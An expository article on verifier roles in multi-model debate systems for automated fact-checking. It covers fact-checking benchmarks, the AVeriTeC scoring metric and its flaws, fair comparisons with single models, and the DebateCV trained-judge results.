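# Verifier roles in language model debate for fact-checking

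## How automated fact-checking works and where debate and verification enter

Fact-checking means assessing whether claims made in speech or writing are true. Journalists mostly do it by hand, and one claim can take a professional several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021). Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of this work. The software is now usually a large language model, a program that learns to write text from very large amounts of existing text. A single model can do the whole job, but in some recent systems several models, called debaters, argue over the answer. Many of these systems also include a verifier, which is a model or an ordinary program that tests an answer, an argument or a source without having to argue for a side.

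### From claim to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into three stages. The first, claim detection, picks out statements worth checking, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January." It excludes "water is wet" as not worth checking and "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody could collect evidence on it. The second, evidence retrieval, searches a collection such as Wikipedia or the web for passages that bear on the claim. The third, claim verification, weighs those passages, gives a verdict and writes a justification for it.

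Researchers often prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems assume their sources are reliable and can report only whether a claim agrees with the evidence. Two other verdicts are common. "Not enough evidence" applies when the passages cannot settle the claim or do not address part of it, and giving this verdict counts as abstaining. "Conflicting evidence" applies when sources contradict each other. Some benchmarks also use it for cherry-picking, where a statement is accurate but misleading, such as the boast that Alice has never lost an election when she has only ever run unopposed.

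A fact-checking system can fail to find the evidence, or find it and misuse it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated these failures by giving a small open model collections in which the right passages were easy to find. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that human annotators had marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the model had the complete evidence.

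One such failure involved the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check examined it in October 2020, in an article on President Muhammadu Buhari's Independence Day speech, and CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists the rating as credible. World Bank data for 2020 put the urban share at 51.96%, or 107 million people, according to the data outlet Dataphyte. HerO, a fact-checking system that relies on one fine-tuned model, still labelled the claim as refuted. According to *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), HerO based its verdict on a passage that gave 36% for 2008 and overlooked more recent evidence for 52% that its search had also returned. HerO's retrieval was the best in a public competition on real-world claims, and a better search would not have prevented this error.

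### Two procedures called debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different purposes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human supervisor to answer directly. In this zero-sum game, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

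Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport because Alice had a reason to bring it up. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. They also intended debate as a way to train models, which could then answer without debating. Fact-checking systems that borrow the format instead run a new debate for every claim.

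Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer before the judge. If the experimenter makes the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen, consultancy looks weak and debate looks good by comparison. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the consultant argue for its own answer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

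In discuss-and-vote debate, models discuss a question without a judge, and the method uses the majority answer if they still disagree at the end. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own, usually over two rounds. The natural comparison is self-consistency, which samples one model several times independently and takes the most common answer.

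In tests by Du and colleagues, debate among three copies of GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, scored 81.8% on arithmetic problems, against 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. The gap was smaller on school mathematics, 85.0% against 81.0%, with error margins of almost four points on each figure. In tests of factual knowledge, debate scored 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and 71.1% on the multiple-choice examination questions of the MMLU benchmark, while a single model scored 66.0% and 63.9%. Du and colleagues left the majority vote out of these factual tests because, they said, individual responses were hard to compare. Though reasonable for biographies, this explanation is weak for multiple-choice answers. Without the majority vote, the results do not show how much of the factual gain came from discussion and how much from asking three times.

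Results for debate with a judge do not carry over to debate without one, or the reverse, because the experiments measure different things. Tests of judged debate measure whether the judge decides more accurately after hearing the arguments, and the debaters may already know the answer. Du and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer that the debaters reached as a group, without a judge.

The incentives also differ. A debater that concedes in front of a judge loses, whereas Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", and some discussions ended in a shared wrong answer that the models affirmed with confidence. Three models that all rely on the 2008 figure for Nigeria could well agree on "refuted" after one exchange. A judged debate with assigned sides would require one model to look for evidence supporting the claim. However, debate sometimes helps a judge only because the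 debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and models that share all their texts cannot expect this benefit.

In DebateCV, the fact-checking system of He and colleagues, debaters argue assigned sides before a judge. The judge reads the same evidence as the debaters, so they can draw its attention to a passage but cannot show it new evidence.

### Where a verifier can stand

A judge is one kind of verifier. The main verifier roles differ in what information the verifier receives and how much power it has over the verdict.

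| Position | What the verifier receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of the debate | The claim, the debaters' arguments and, in some designs, the evidence | The final verdict, with reasons |
| Source check | A verdict or an argument, with the passages behind it | Acceptance, or an objection that may change the verdict |
| Critic | The claim and one proposed answer | Agreement or disagreement, with reasons, for a judge to weigh |
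| Ballot | The claim, or the answers already proposed | One vote, which joins the count or replaces another vote |
| Override | The claim and the majority's decision | A decision that stands whatever the count was |

**Judge.** In a debate over the Nigeria claim, the model arguing for it would cite the 52% figure, and its opponent would cite the 36%. The judge would see both figures with their dates and could use the word "current" in the claim to choose between them. This fails if the judge treats the two figures as conflicting evidence and doesn't choose. He and colleagues found that judges without special training often gave a neutral verdict even when the evidence was sufficient.

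Checking sources does not require an opponent. Pavlíček and colleagues use a program that applies fixed rules after a model has judged the evidence. For each passage, the model must state whether it supports or refutes the claim and how confident it is in that judgment. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the model judged at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. That rule alone would not have caught the Nigeria error, since the 2008 passage does contradict the claim. The requirement to judge every passage, including the one with the 52% figure, would have been more likely to expose the error, as would a rule that compares the date of a source with the date the claim is about.

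Such rules can replace one wrong verdict with another. One claim in the same study was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and correctly rejected that verdict, but changed it to "not enough information" instead of "refuted".

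**Critic.** Elasky and colleagues tested this role on programming and logic problems, not on fact-checking. One model proposes a solution. A critic says whether it agrees and argues why, but does not write a rival solution. A judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In fact-checking, given the answer "refuted, because the urban share was 36% in 2008", a critic could object that the figure is twelve years older than the claim, even without knowing the current share. The objection would defeat the argument for "refuted", but establishing "supported" would require someone to bring in the newer figure.

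**Ballot.** A verifier can also cast a vote. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) examines panels of seven model judges on programming tasks, where the verifier's vote replaces one judge's. A single replacement can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. Suppose four of seven models refute the Nigeria claim and three support it. Replacing one of the four with a correct vote in support reverses the verdict, while adding that vote as an eighth would produce a tie. If all seven models rely on the 2008 figure, one correct vote doesn't change the verdict.

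A verifier could be used to break ties. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), which studies reasoning by groups of models, a judge reads the final candidate answers only when the vote is tied and picks the one with the best support.

In an **override**, the verifier's verdict replaces the panel's, whatever the size of the majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), whose verifier runs code rather than consulting factual sources, contrasts this with replacing a single vote. An override can correct a panel that is unanimously wrong, but it can also overturn any correct decision. In the Nigeria example, a verifier that looked up the World Bank figure would correct seven models that had all refuted the claim, while one that had itself picked out the 2008 passage would wrongly overrule seven models that had supported it.

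### The newsroom panel

He and colleagues cite a human practice as their model: the "star chamber" of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, in which editors review a reporter's proposed rating. Nieman Lab's *Inside the Star Chamber* (2012) gives an eyewitness account. A congressman had said that 83 percent of doctors had considered leaving the profession because of Obamacare. The reporter, Louis Jacobson, had conducted five interviews, studied the survey data and recommended the rating False. The editor Bill Adair then went through four set questions:

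- Is the claim literally true?
- Is there another way to read it?
- Did the speaker prove it?
- How did PolitiFact handle similar claims in the past?

One editor asked whether the claim deserved the harsher rating, Pants on Fire. After a short discussion, the panel kept the rating at False. Three editors decide the rating, and two votes are enough, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. PolitiFact also describes a majority vote of three.

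The panel resembles a debate system less closely than the citation suggests, because nobody was assigned to argue that the congressman was right. The editors examined one proposed answer, as a critic does, and then voted on it. They also worked from a list of questions that did not depend on which side anyone favoured. A reporter who wanted to refute the Nigeria claim with a figure from 2008 would have had to consider whether the claim was literally true, and the word "current" would have made the date hard to miss. The Nieman Lab reporter watched four rulings and called the other three uneventful, so the account describes the procedure but does not establish how often the questions change a rating or whether they prevent errors.

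Another debater reading the same passages as HerO might have noticed the 52% figure, or it might equally have repeated the 36% figure and made the wrong verdict look better supported. A verifier that is just another copy of the model reading the same page could make the same mistake, and its mistake would have more influence on the verdict. So what does a verifier add that another debater does not?

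## Fact-checking benchmarks and fair comparisons with a single model

Researchers test fact-checking systems on benchmarks, which are collections of claims that human annotators have already labeled with verdicts. The choice of benchmark can make a debate look better or worse than it is. Some benchmarks supply the evidence and test only how well a system reads it, while others also test how well it finds evidence. The choice of system to compare the debate with matters just as much, because a debate calls its models several times for each claim, while a single model may answer in one call.

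### What the benchmarks contain

A claim's gold evidence is the set of passages that annotators selected for it. The benchmarks below differ mainly in where that evidence comes from and whether a system has to find it.

| Benchmark | Size | Verdicts | Evidence | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | About 185,000 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence | Wikipedia sentences | Annotators wrote the claims for the purpose; a model can often guess the verdict from the wording |
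| FEVEROUS | About 87,000 claims | Same three | Wikipedia sentences and table cells | Purpose-written claims; only about 5% lack enough evidence |
| HOVER | About 26,000 claims | Supported, not supported | Two to four Wikipedia articles per claim | One label covers both refuted and unproven claims |
| AVeriTeC | 5,783 claims by 2024, and 1,000 more in 2025 | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence | Web pages, recorded as questions and answers | About two-thirds of claims are false; some published fact-checks leaked into the 2024 evidence |
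| SciFact | 1,409 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence | 5,183 abstracts of research papers | Small; experts wrote the claims |
| Check-COVID | About 1,500 claims | Same three | Passages from research articles | Small; one subject, on which the science moved quickly |
| VitaminC | More than 400,000 pairs of claim and passage | Same three | One Wikipedia passage per pair | No search |
| WiCE | About 2,000 claims | Supported, partially supported, not supported | Web pages that Wikipedia cites | No search; "not supported" does not mean false |
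| RAGTruth | Almost 18,000 answers written by models | Annotators mark the unsupported parts | The texts the model had to work from | Tests faithfulness to a source, even a mistaken one; models from 2023 wrote the answers |

AVeriTeC is the closest of these to a fact-checker's work. Its claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations, and its evidence had to be on the web before the claim was made. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise purpose-written claims like those in FEVER and FEVEROUS as unrepresentative of real use in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Language models are also trained on Wikipedia, so they may classify a FEVER claim correctly without being given any evidence, which would leave little for a debate or a verifier to correct.

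HOVER is more promising for debate because each claim combines several facts. Pavlíček and colleagues give a constructed example: "The founder of Acme was born in France." To check it, a system needs separate passages establishing that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder and that Alder is in France. A debater assigned to refute the claim has a reason to look for the least supported of these facts. However, HOVER has no separate verdict for missing evidence, so it cannot be used to test whether a system abstains at the right time.

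With VitaminC, WiCE and RAGTruth, all the models read the same short text, so debate can help only through closer reading. Scoring rules also affect the results. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) merged refuted claims with those that lacked enough evidence and counted any abstention as an error, so a panel that abstained on a doubtful case could never score better than by guessing.

Accuracy can mislead when one verdict dominates. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 71.9% of the claims have the verdict "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 71.9% accurate. Macro-F1 is stricter because it averages the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. F1 combines precision (for example, how many of a system's "refuted" verdicts are right) with recall (how many of the refuted claims it finds). The same program would have an F1 of 0.84 on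 refuted claims and zero on the other three verdicts, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.21.

Results on one benchmark also transfer badly to another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine models on four datasets. Sanctuary, a system from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, was the best on SciFact with a macro-F1 of 0.70, but fell to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media. The highest accuracy on ClimateCheck, 61.8%, came from a model that read only the claims and no evidence. A debate system should at least beat a claim-only model before anyone credits its arguments.

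### How the AVeriTeC score works

In November 2020, the American congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. AVeriTeC's gold evidence consists of three questions with answers, which give gross emissions of 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, followed by an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The gold verdict is conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

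A system has to return its evidence along with its verdict, and the AVeriTeC score counts the verdict only if that evidence is close enough to the gold evidence. In the 2024 competition, a program measured closeness with METEOR, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts from 0 to 1. The program paired each gold item with at most one retrieved item, chose the pairing with the highest total and averaged over the gold items:

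evidence score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of gold items, and each m is the METEOR score of one pair, or zero for an unpaired gold item. Only the first ten retrieved items counted. If the evidence score was below 0.25, the system received no credit for that claim, even if its verdict was correct.

Suppose a system gives the right verdict on Griffith's claim and returns two items, which match the gold figures for 2007 and 2017 with METEOR scores of 0.40 and 0.30. The third gold item has no match, so the evidence score is 0.70 / 3 = 0.23, which is too low for the verdict to count. If the system submits one of its items twice, the copy can pair with the third gold item, and even a poor match of 0.10 raises the evidence score to 0.27. The verdict now counts, although the system has found nothing new. These METEOR scores are invented, but when Schlichtkrull and colleagues added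 two copies of each question to their baseline system's answers, its AVeriTeC score rose by half a point.

METEOR was also poor at detecting differences in meaning. One system's evidence gave different numbers from the gold evidence but still scored highly because the wording was similar. In a hand-rated sample, the evidence score had practically no correlation (0.005) with how much of the gold evidence the system covered.

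He and colleagues used this version of the score for DebateCV. They gave the debate and the single models the same retrieved passages, so the threshold excluded the same claims for all of them. METEOR's faults therefore affect the level of the systems' scores more than their ranking. HerO, the fine-tuned single system, had an accuracy of 70.2% and an AVeriTeC score of 52.6%.

The organisers dropped METEOR for the second competition. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, illustrate the problem with a question about drinking in South Africa. One answer is that the country ranked ninth out of 53 African countries, and another is that the average is 7.1 litres per person. Both may be valid evidence, but they share few words. The replacement metric comes from *Ev2R* (2024). It uses a language model to split the gold evidence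 into single facts and check which of them the retrieved evidence supports. A verdict counts if more than half of the facts are supported. The correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to about 0.40, a large improvement but still far from close agreement.

The winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but this does not mean that systems got worse, because the organisers had changed the measure, the test claims and the rules. Systems now had to use open models that could run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim on average. The new measure also affected the ranking. The winning team had come third in 2024, and *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) attributes its rise to first partly to the new scoring, since the team had made no major change to its system.

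In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) again measured how much of the gold evidence a system had found, this time with a threshold of 0.3. The winner scored 55%, close to DebateCV's best score on AVeriTeC, but these scores can't be used to rank the two systems because they come from different claims and measures.

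### The two rare verdicts

Systems in all three competitions were weak on claims where the correct verdict is that the evidence is missing or contradictory. The table gives AVeriTeC scores by gold verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2026 row is for the claims with images.

| Systems | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, winner | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
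| 2024, average | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2025, winner | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2025, average | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2026, winner | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The winner's 0.29 in the last row represents only two correct answers, because only about seven of the 352 test claims had conflicting evidence.

These scores depend on the evidence as well as the verdict, so bad searches could explain part of the failure, but not all of it. In 2024, human raters gave their own verdicts on a small sample of the evidence that the systems had retrieved. Where the raters found the evidence insufficient, the systems had given the same verdict in only 22% of cases and had answered "refuted" in 60%.

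Models can also give the rare verdicts too often. The team Papelo stopped its model from giving either of them for this reason, and came fifth out of 21 teams. Of the 500 AVeriTeC claims that He and colleagues used for testing, 14.6% have one of the rare verdicts, so a system that never gives them could still reach 85.4% accuracy, which is higher than any system in their tests achieved, even with gold evidence. A debate could therefore be more accurate than a single model simply because it gives the rare verdicts less often, and only separate results for each verdict would show this.

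### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of debate against a single model needs the same underlying model, evidence and training data for both. It also needs a matched budget, so that the single model may use as many calls or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the debate. Finally, the test should compare debate with a strong single system that can search the web.

In Ji's results, the panel's advantage depends on which single model it is compared with. A panel of three GPT-5.5 models, making six calls per claim, beat one call to GPT-5 mini by 8.5 points on VitaminC. When Ji repeated the comparison with a single reasoning model, the panel was 1.3 points behind. Ji therefore treats the 8.5-point gap as a difference between two systems and does not attribute it to debate. The panel's accuracy also varied with the order of speakers. On SciFact, it ranged from 73.2%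 to 81.2% across the six possible orders, so one run in one order is weak evidence.

Better evidence can raise accuracy more than debate does. With the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, HerO's accuracy rose from 70.2% on retrieved passages to 80.4% on gold evidence. DebateCV, with the same model as judge and the same retrieved passages, reached 72.8%. If a debate system had better evidence than the system it was compared with, the evidence alone could account for a gain of 2.6 points. Usmanova and colleagues found that gold evidence added 14 to 22 points across models.

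The comparison with HerO also shows why training data matters. He and colleagues trained their judge on debates about 3,068 AVeriTeC claims, and HerO was trained on the same claims. If they had compared their system only with an untrained Llama model, which scored 62.4%, the debate would have appeared to add 10.4 points instead of 2.6.

He and colleagues did not give DebateCV and HerO the same number of model calls. Judging by the number of rounds they report, DebateCV made about four calls per claim on average, while HerO gave its verdict in one. They also tested a majority vote among three models, which scored 63.8% with Llama, but those models had no special training. A fairer comparison would use HerO with self-consistency over four or more samples, which they did not test.

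A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Take 100 claims that are either supported or refuted. On 80 of them, a model gives the right verdict in three tries out of four. On the other 20, something such as an outdated figure misleads it, and it is right in only one try out of four. Suppose three debaters using this model speak twice each, which makes six calls per claim, and get 70 claims right.

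| Method | Calls per claim | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Debate | 6 | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Majority of six independent answers | 6 | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The results for the single model are expected values, rounded to whole claims, with ties settled by a coin toss. Debate is five points better than one answer and four points worse than a majority vote over six. A researcher who compared debate only with the single answer would report that debate works. Repeated sampling does well because it averages out the random errors on the 80 claims, but it lowers accuracy on the other 20, where the majority is usually wrong. Debate does better on those 20, a difference that the totals alone would hide, and a verifier with a different source of information could also be useful there.

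Even a comparison that matches the number of calls somewhat favours the debate. A debater in the second round has to read what the others wrote in the first, so its call uses more tokens than a fresh answer to the same question. A strict comparison would match tokens or cost.

For the same budget reasons, a debate over a fixed set of passages should be compared with a strong single-model baseline. If the limit is six calls, that baseline should be a single system that uses some of them for further searches instead of arguments.

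### How well single systems do in 2026

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system without any debate. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses language models to assess what it finds and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmark datasets. This is a strong result, though labelling claims "supported" or "not supported", as RealTiCheck does, is easier than choosing among AVeriTeC's four verdicts.

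Restricting the evidence to relevant documents from mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 19.1%. For combining documents, a threshold that requires a minimum share of the evidence to support the claim often worked better than a simple majority. A debate system that reads unfiltered search results would therefore start at a disadvantage against RealTiCheck, however good its arguments.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. At a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" labels. A threshold of 25% balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 on supported claims of 0.83 overall and 0.87 where the fact-checkers were unanimous. A newsroom could set the threshold according to which error it most wants to avoid, requiring more support on an ordinary day and less during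 an emergency, when missing a true report may do more harm.

Another advantage of fresh claims is that a model cannot have read the published fact-check during training, as it may have with older benchmarks. The winning team in the 2026 competition used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025. Only 22 of the 352 test claims appeared after that month.

Scores for recent frontier models on these benchmarks are patchy. In the 2026 competition, the systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored 55% and 54%, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 35%. The GPT-5.1 system also retrieved much less of the gold evidence, so its lower score may be due more to its search than to the model. In Ji's tests, which supplied the evidence, GPT-5 mini working alone had an accuracy of 82.8% on WiCE, 81.3% on SciFact, 76.8% on VitaminC and 63.8% on RAGTruth. Those tests used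 samples of 250 to 500 items with two possible answers, so the figures are not comparable with results on the full benchmarks.

None of the studies discussed here reports a score for a 2026 frontier model working alone on AVeriTeC's text claims, or on FEVEROUS, HOVER or Check-COVID. The single models compared with DebateCV on AVeriTeC were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models, all from 2024. The 2.6-point gain over HerO therefore does not show whether debate would still help a current model, which might read the evidence correctly the first time.

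Practitioners already use newer systems without waiting for such scores. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), the researcher Mike Caulfield describes leaving an automated agent to check 82 social media photos overnight. In a picture supposedly taken on a shopping trip in 2004, the agent found copies of an Xbox game that did not reach North American shops until June 2005. Caulfield gives no accuracy figure and says the results still need human validation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact may provide a more systematic test. It is building a benchmark that puts the same questions to leading models every day, and its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promised a first report for mid-October 2026. The planned measures include whether answers rely on outdated data, as HerO's verdict on Nigeria did.

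## A judge that reads the debate and gives the verdict

In DebateCV, one debater must defend the claim and the other must attack it, both using the same passages as the judge. The judge decides when to end the debate and gives the verdict.

### How a DebateCV debate runs

1. The affirmative debater opens. Its instructions are to break the claim into parts and support it with the most relevant passages, giving the content and web address of each.
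2. The negative debater replies to this opening and cites passages against the claim.
3. The judge summarises what the round has added and notes what evidence each side lacks. It ends the debate if the debaters are only repeating themselves.
4. Otherwise the affirmative debater answers the rebuttal, the negative debater replies, and the judge assesses the new round. There are at most three rounds.
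5. The judge chooses one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts and writes a justification.

The judge does not have to declare a winner. If both debaters have a weak case, it can answer "not enough evidence".

One example from He and colleagues is the claim that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require anyone to give medical care to a baby who survives an abortion. Lawmakers had rejected amendments proposing such a duty. HerO, the single system trained without debate, treated the rejection as proof that no duty existed and labelled the claim "supported". The affirmative debater made the same argument. The negative debater quoted the Act itself, which already contains a "duty to provide medical care", and argued that lawmakers had rejected the amendments because they were redundant. The judge gave more weight to the text of the Act and correctly answered "refuted".

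HerO had the same passages, so the debate added a second interpretation of the rejected amendments rather than a missing fact. A model had to look for that interpretation because its role was to attack the claim.

Assigning debaters fixed sides also produces bad arguments. On the false claim that the COVID-19 pandemic was pre-planned with the help of Bill Gates, the affirmative debater treated Gates's earlier warnings as a sign of foreknowledge. On the true claim that a police officer would face disciplinary action for wearing a "Trump 2020" mask to the polls, the negative debater objected that "disciplinary action" was vague. The judge has to discount such arguments, and it did so in both cases. On the claim that Premier Daniel Andrews of Victoria had sold water rights to China, both debaters speculated from indirect evidence, and the judge correctly answered "not enough evidence". All three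 examples come from He and colleagues, who specially trained the judge and chose the examples to illustrate its successes.

### Accuracy with and without a trained judge

The table gives accuracy on 500 AVeriTeC claims, in percent. HerO and InFact, another single-model fact-checking system, each supplied one set of retrieved passages.

| System | Model giving the verdict | HerO's passages | InFact's passages | Gold evidence |
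|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 65.0 | 76.8 |
| Debate, untrained judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.8 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| HerO (single model, trained) | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 67.8 | 80.4 |
| Debate, trained judge | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |
| Single model, untrained | GPT-4o | 63.8 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| Debate, untrained judge | GPT-4o | 65.4 | 66.2 | 78.8 |

With an untrained Llama judge, the debate scored 8.6 points lower than the same model working alone on HerO's passages. The judge had read everything the single model had, so either the arguments or the way it handled them must have made its decisions worse.

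Training the judge reversed the result, and the debate beat HerO by 2.6 points in accuracy, or 13 claims out of 500. On the AVeriTeC score, which also requires adequate evidence, the lead was 1.8 points. With InFact's passages, the accuracy lead grew to 5.8 points, partly because HerO did worse. InFact's passages were probably not poorer evidence, since the untrained Llama model did better with them than with HerO's. HerO's training may have carried over badly to passages from another search.

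GPT-4o did much better as an untrained judge, but the debate still helped little. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the debate scored 1.6 points higher on HerO's passages, 0.4 lower on InFact's and 2.8 lower on gold evidence. With InFact's prompts, GPT-4o alone scored 68.6% on HerO's passages, higher than the debate it judged.

### Why the untrained judge does badly

The untrained Llama judge gave too many neutral verdicts. It answered "not enough evidence" on 25.0% of the claims that had a different correct verdict, and "conflicting evidence" on 6.3% of the claims for which that was wrong. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of how model judges use neutral verdicts, the correct verdict is "not enough evidence" for 35 of the 500 claims and "conflicting evidence" for 38. The judge therefore made about 116 errors of the first kind and 29 of the second, which together account for about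 145 of its 231 errors.

After training, the rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%, about seven claims in all. This is a large improvement, but a judge that never gave a neutral verdict would have rates of zero. The trained judge still abstained at least once, on the water-rights claim. He and colleagues do not report how many of the 73 claims with a neutral gold verdict it got right, so it may have become decisive partly by giving firm verdicts on those claims too. Usmanova and colleagues found this fault in other models trained on AVeriTeC. The models gave "refuted", which makes up nearly 60% of the training labels, too often, and several never answered "conflicting evidence".

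The errors of the untrained judge were most frequent in long debates:

| Length of debate | Untrained judge: claims | Correct | Trained judge: claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 277 | 69% | 330 | 79% |
| Two rounds | 125 | 38% | 151 | 62% |
| Three rounds | 98 | 31% | 19 | 58% |

The judge decides which debates to prolong, and presumably prolongs the difficult ones, so the table doesn't show that extra rounds cause errors. The extra rounds were still not enough to make up for the difficulty of those claims, and the trained judge seldom extended a debate to a third round.

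He and colleagues suggest that the cause is conformity bias, the tendency of a language model to avoid contradicting what others have said. A neutral verdict contradicts the two debaters least. This explanation is plausible because the format guarantees that someone will argue each side of even an obvious claim, but they did not test it directly, for example by giving the judge one-sided transcripts. A general reluctance of models to take sides would not explain the result, because in *Cherry-pick Override*, model judges given the gold evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims used the neutral verdicts too little. Poor search results cannot be the whole explanation either, because the untrained debate was also 10.2 points behind the single model on gold evidence.

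### Training the judge on synthetic debates

To train a judge, He and colleagues needed debates about claims whose correct verdicts were known. No such collection existed, so they generated one with a method they call Debate-SFT. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired output.

To train the judge, He and colleagues first ran the untrained system on the 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set, with gold evidence. The judge's verdict was wrong on 936 of them. For each of these, they gave GPT-4o the debate and the correct verdict, and it wrote a justification that derived the verdict from the arguments. They then trained the judge to read a debate and produce the correct verdict with its justification.

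A justification written to fit a known answer may make a debate look more conclusive than it was. To check quality, He and colleagues had people with postgraduate training in communications or journalism rate 50 samples on a three-point scale. The top two categories received 96.2% of the ratings for the debates and 94.8% of those for the justifications. However, the raters judged the justifications on whether they summarised the debate accurately, which is a weaker test than whether the correct side made the decisive point.

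He and colleagues also trained judges on parts of the material:

| Debates used for training | Number | Accuracy on HerO's passages | Accuracy on gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.8% | 66.6% |
| Those with an originally correct verdict | 2,132 | 63.0% | 76.4% |
| Those with a corrected verdict | 936 | 70.8% | 76.8% |
| All | 3,068 | 72.8% | 83.4% |

The 936 corrected debates alone produced 17 of the 19 points gained on retrieved passages, although there were more than twice as many debates that the judge had already decided correctly. Those could teach the judge little about its bias, while the corrected debates showed it what to answer where it had gone wrong. Adding the correctly decided debates to the corrected ones helped more when the evidence was good, raising accuracy by 6.6 points on gold evidence but only 2.0 on retrieved passages.

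The 19 points measure the value of training a judge, not the value of debate. Single models also gain a great deal from AVeriTeC's training set. *HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama 3.1 70B, without debate, scored 54.0% with ten worked examples in its prompt and 75.2% after fine-tuning. Much of what models learn from this training is probably how AVeriTeC's annotators use the four labels, which they need with or without a debate.

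DebateCV's 2.6-point lead over HerO is a better estimate of what the debate added, though the training material also differed. HerO was trained on the annotators' justifications, while DebateCV's judge was trained on full debates and, for the corrected verdicts, on justifications by GPT-4o. He and colleagues did not include a control that trained a single model on equally detailed explanations, which would separate the effect of the debate from that of the training material.

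Changing the debaters had little effect. With the same trained Llama judge, accuracy was 72.8% when GPT-4o mini argued both sides, 72.6% with Llama 3.1 8B and 71.8% with Qwen 2.5 7B. DebateCV therefore did not beat HerO only because a stronger model did the arguing. Training the judge changed accuracy by 19 points, compared with one point for replacing the debaters, so the judge was the bottleneck, at least among these debaters. All three debaters were small models from 2024, so a much stronger debater might still find arguments that they missed.

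### Ratings of the explanations

A fact-checker who has to publish a verdict also needs a usable explanation. He et al. asked 36 people trained in fact-checking to rate, from 1 to 5, the justifications that DebateCV and HerO gave for 50 claims both systems had judged correctly. At least three people rated each justification, and the two systems' justifications appeared in random order.

| Quality rated | HerO | DebateCV | Preferred DebateCV | Preferred HerO |
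|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the evidence | 2.60 | 3.67 | 57.6% | 14.9% |
| Acknowledgement of uncertainty | 2.22 | 3.07 | 50.5% | 16.7% |
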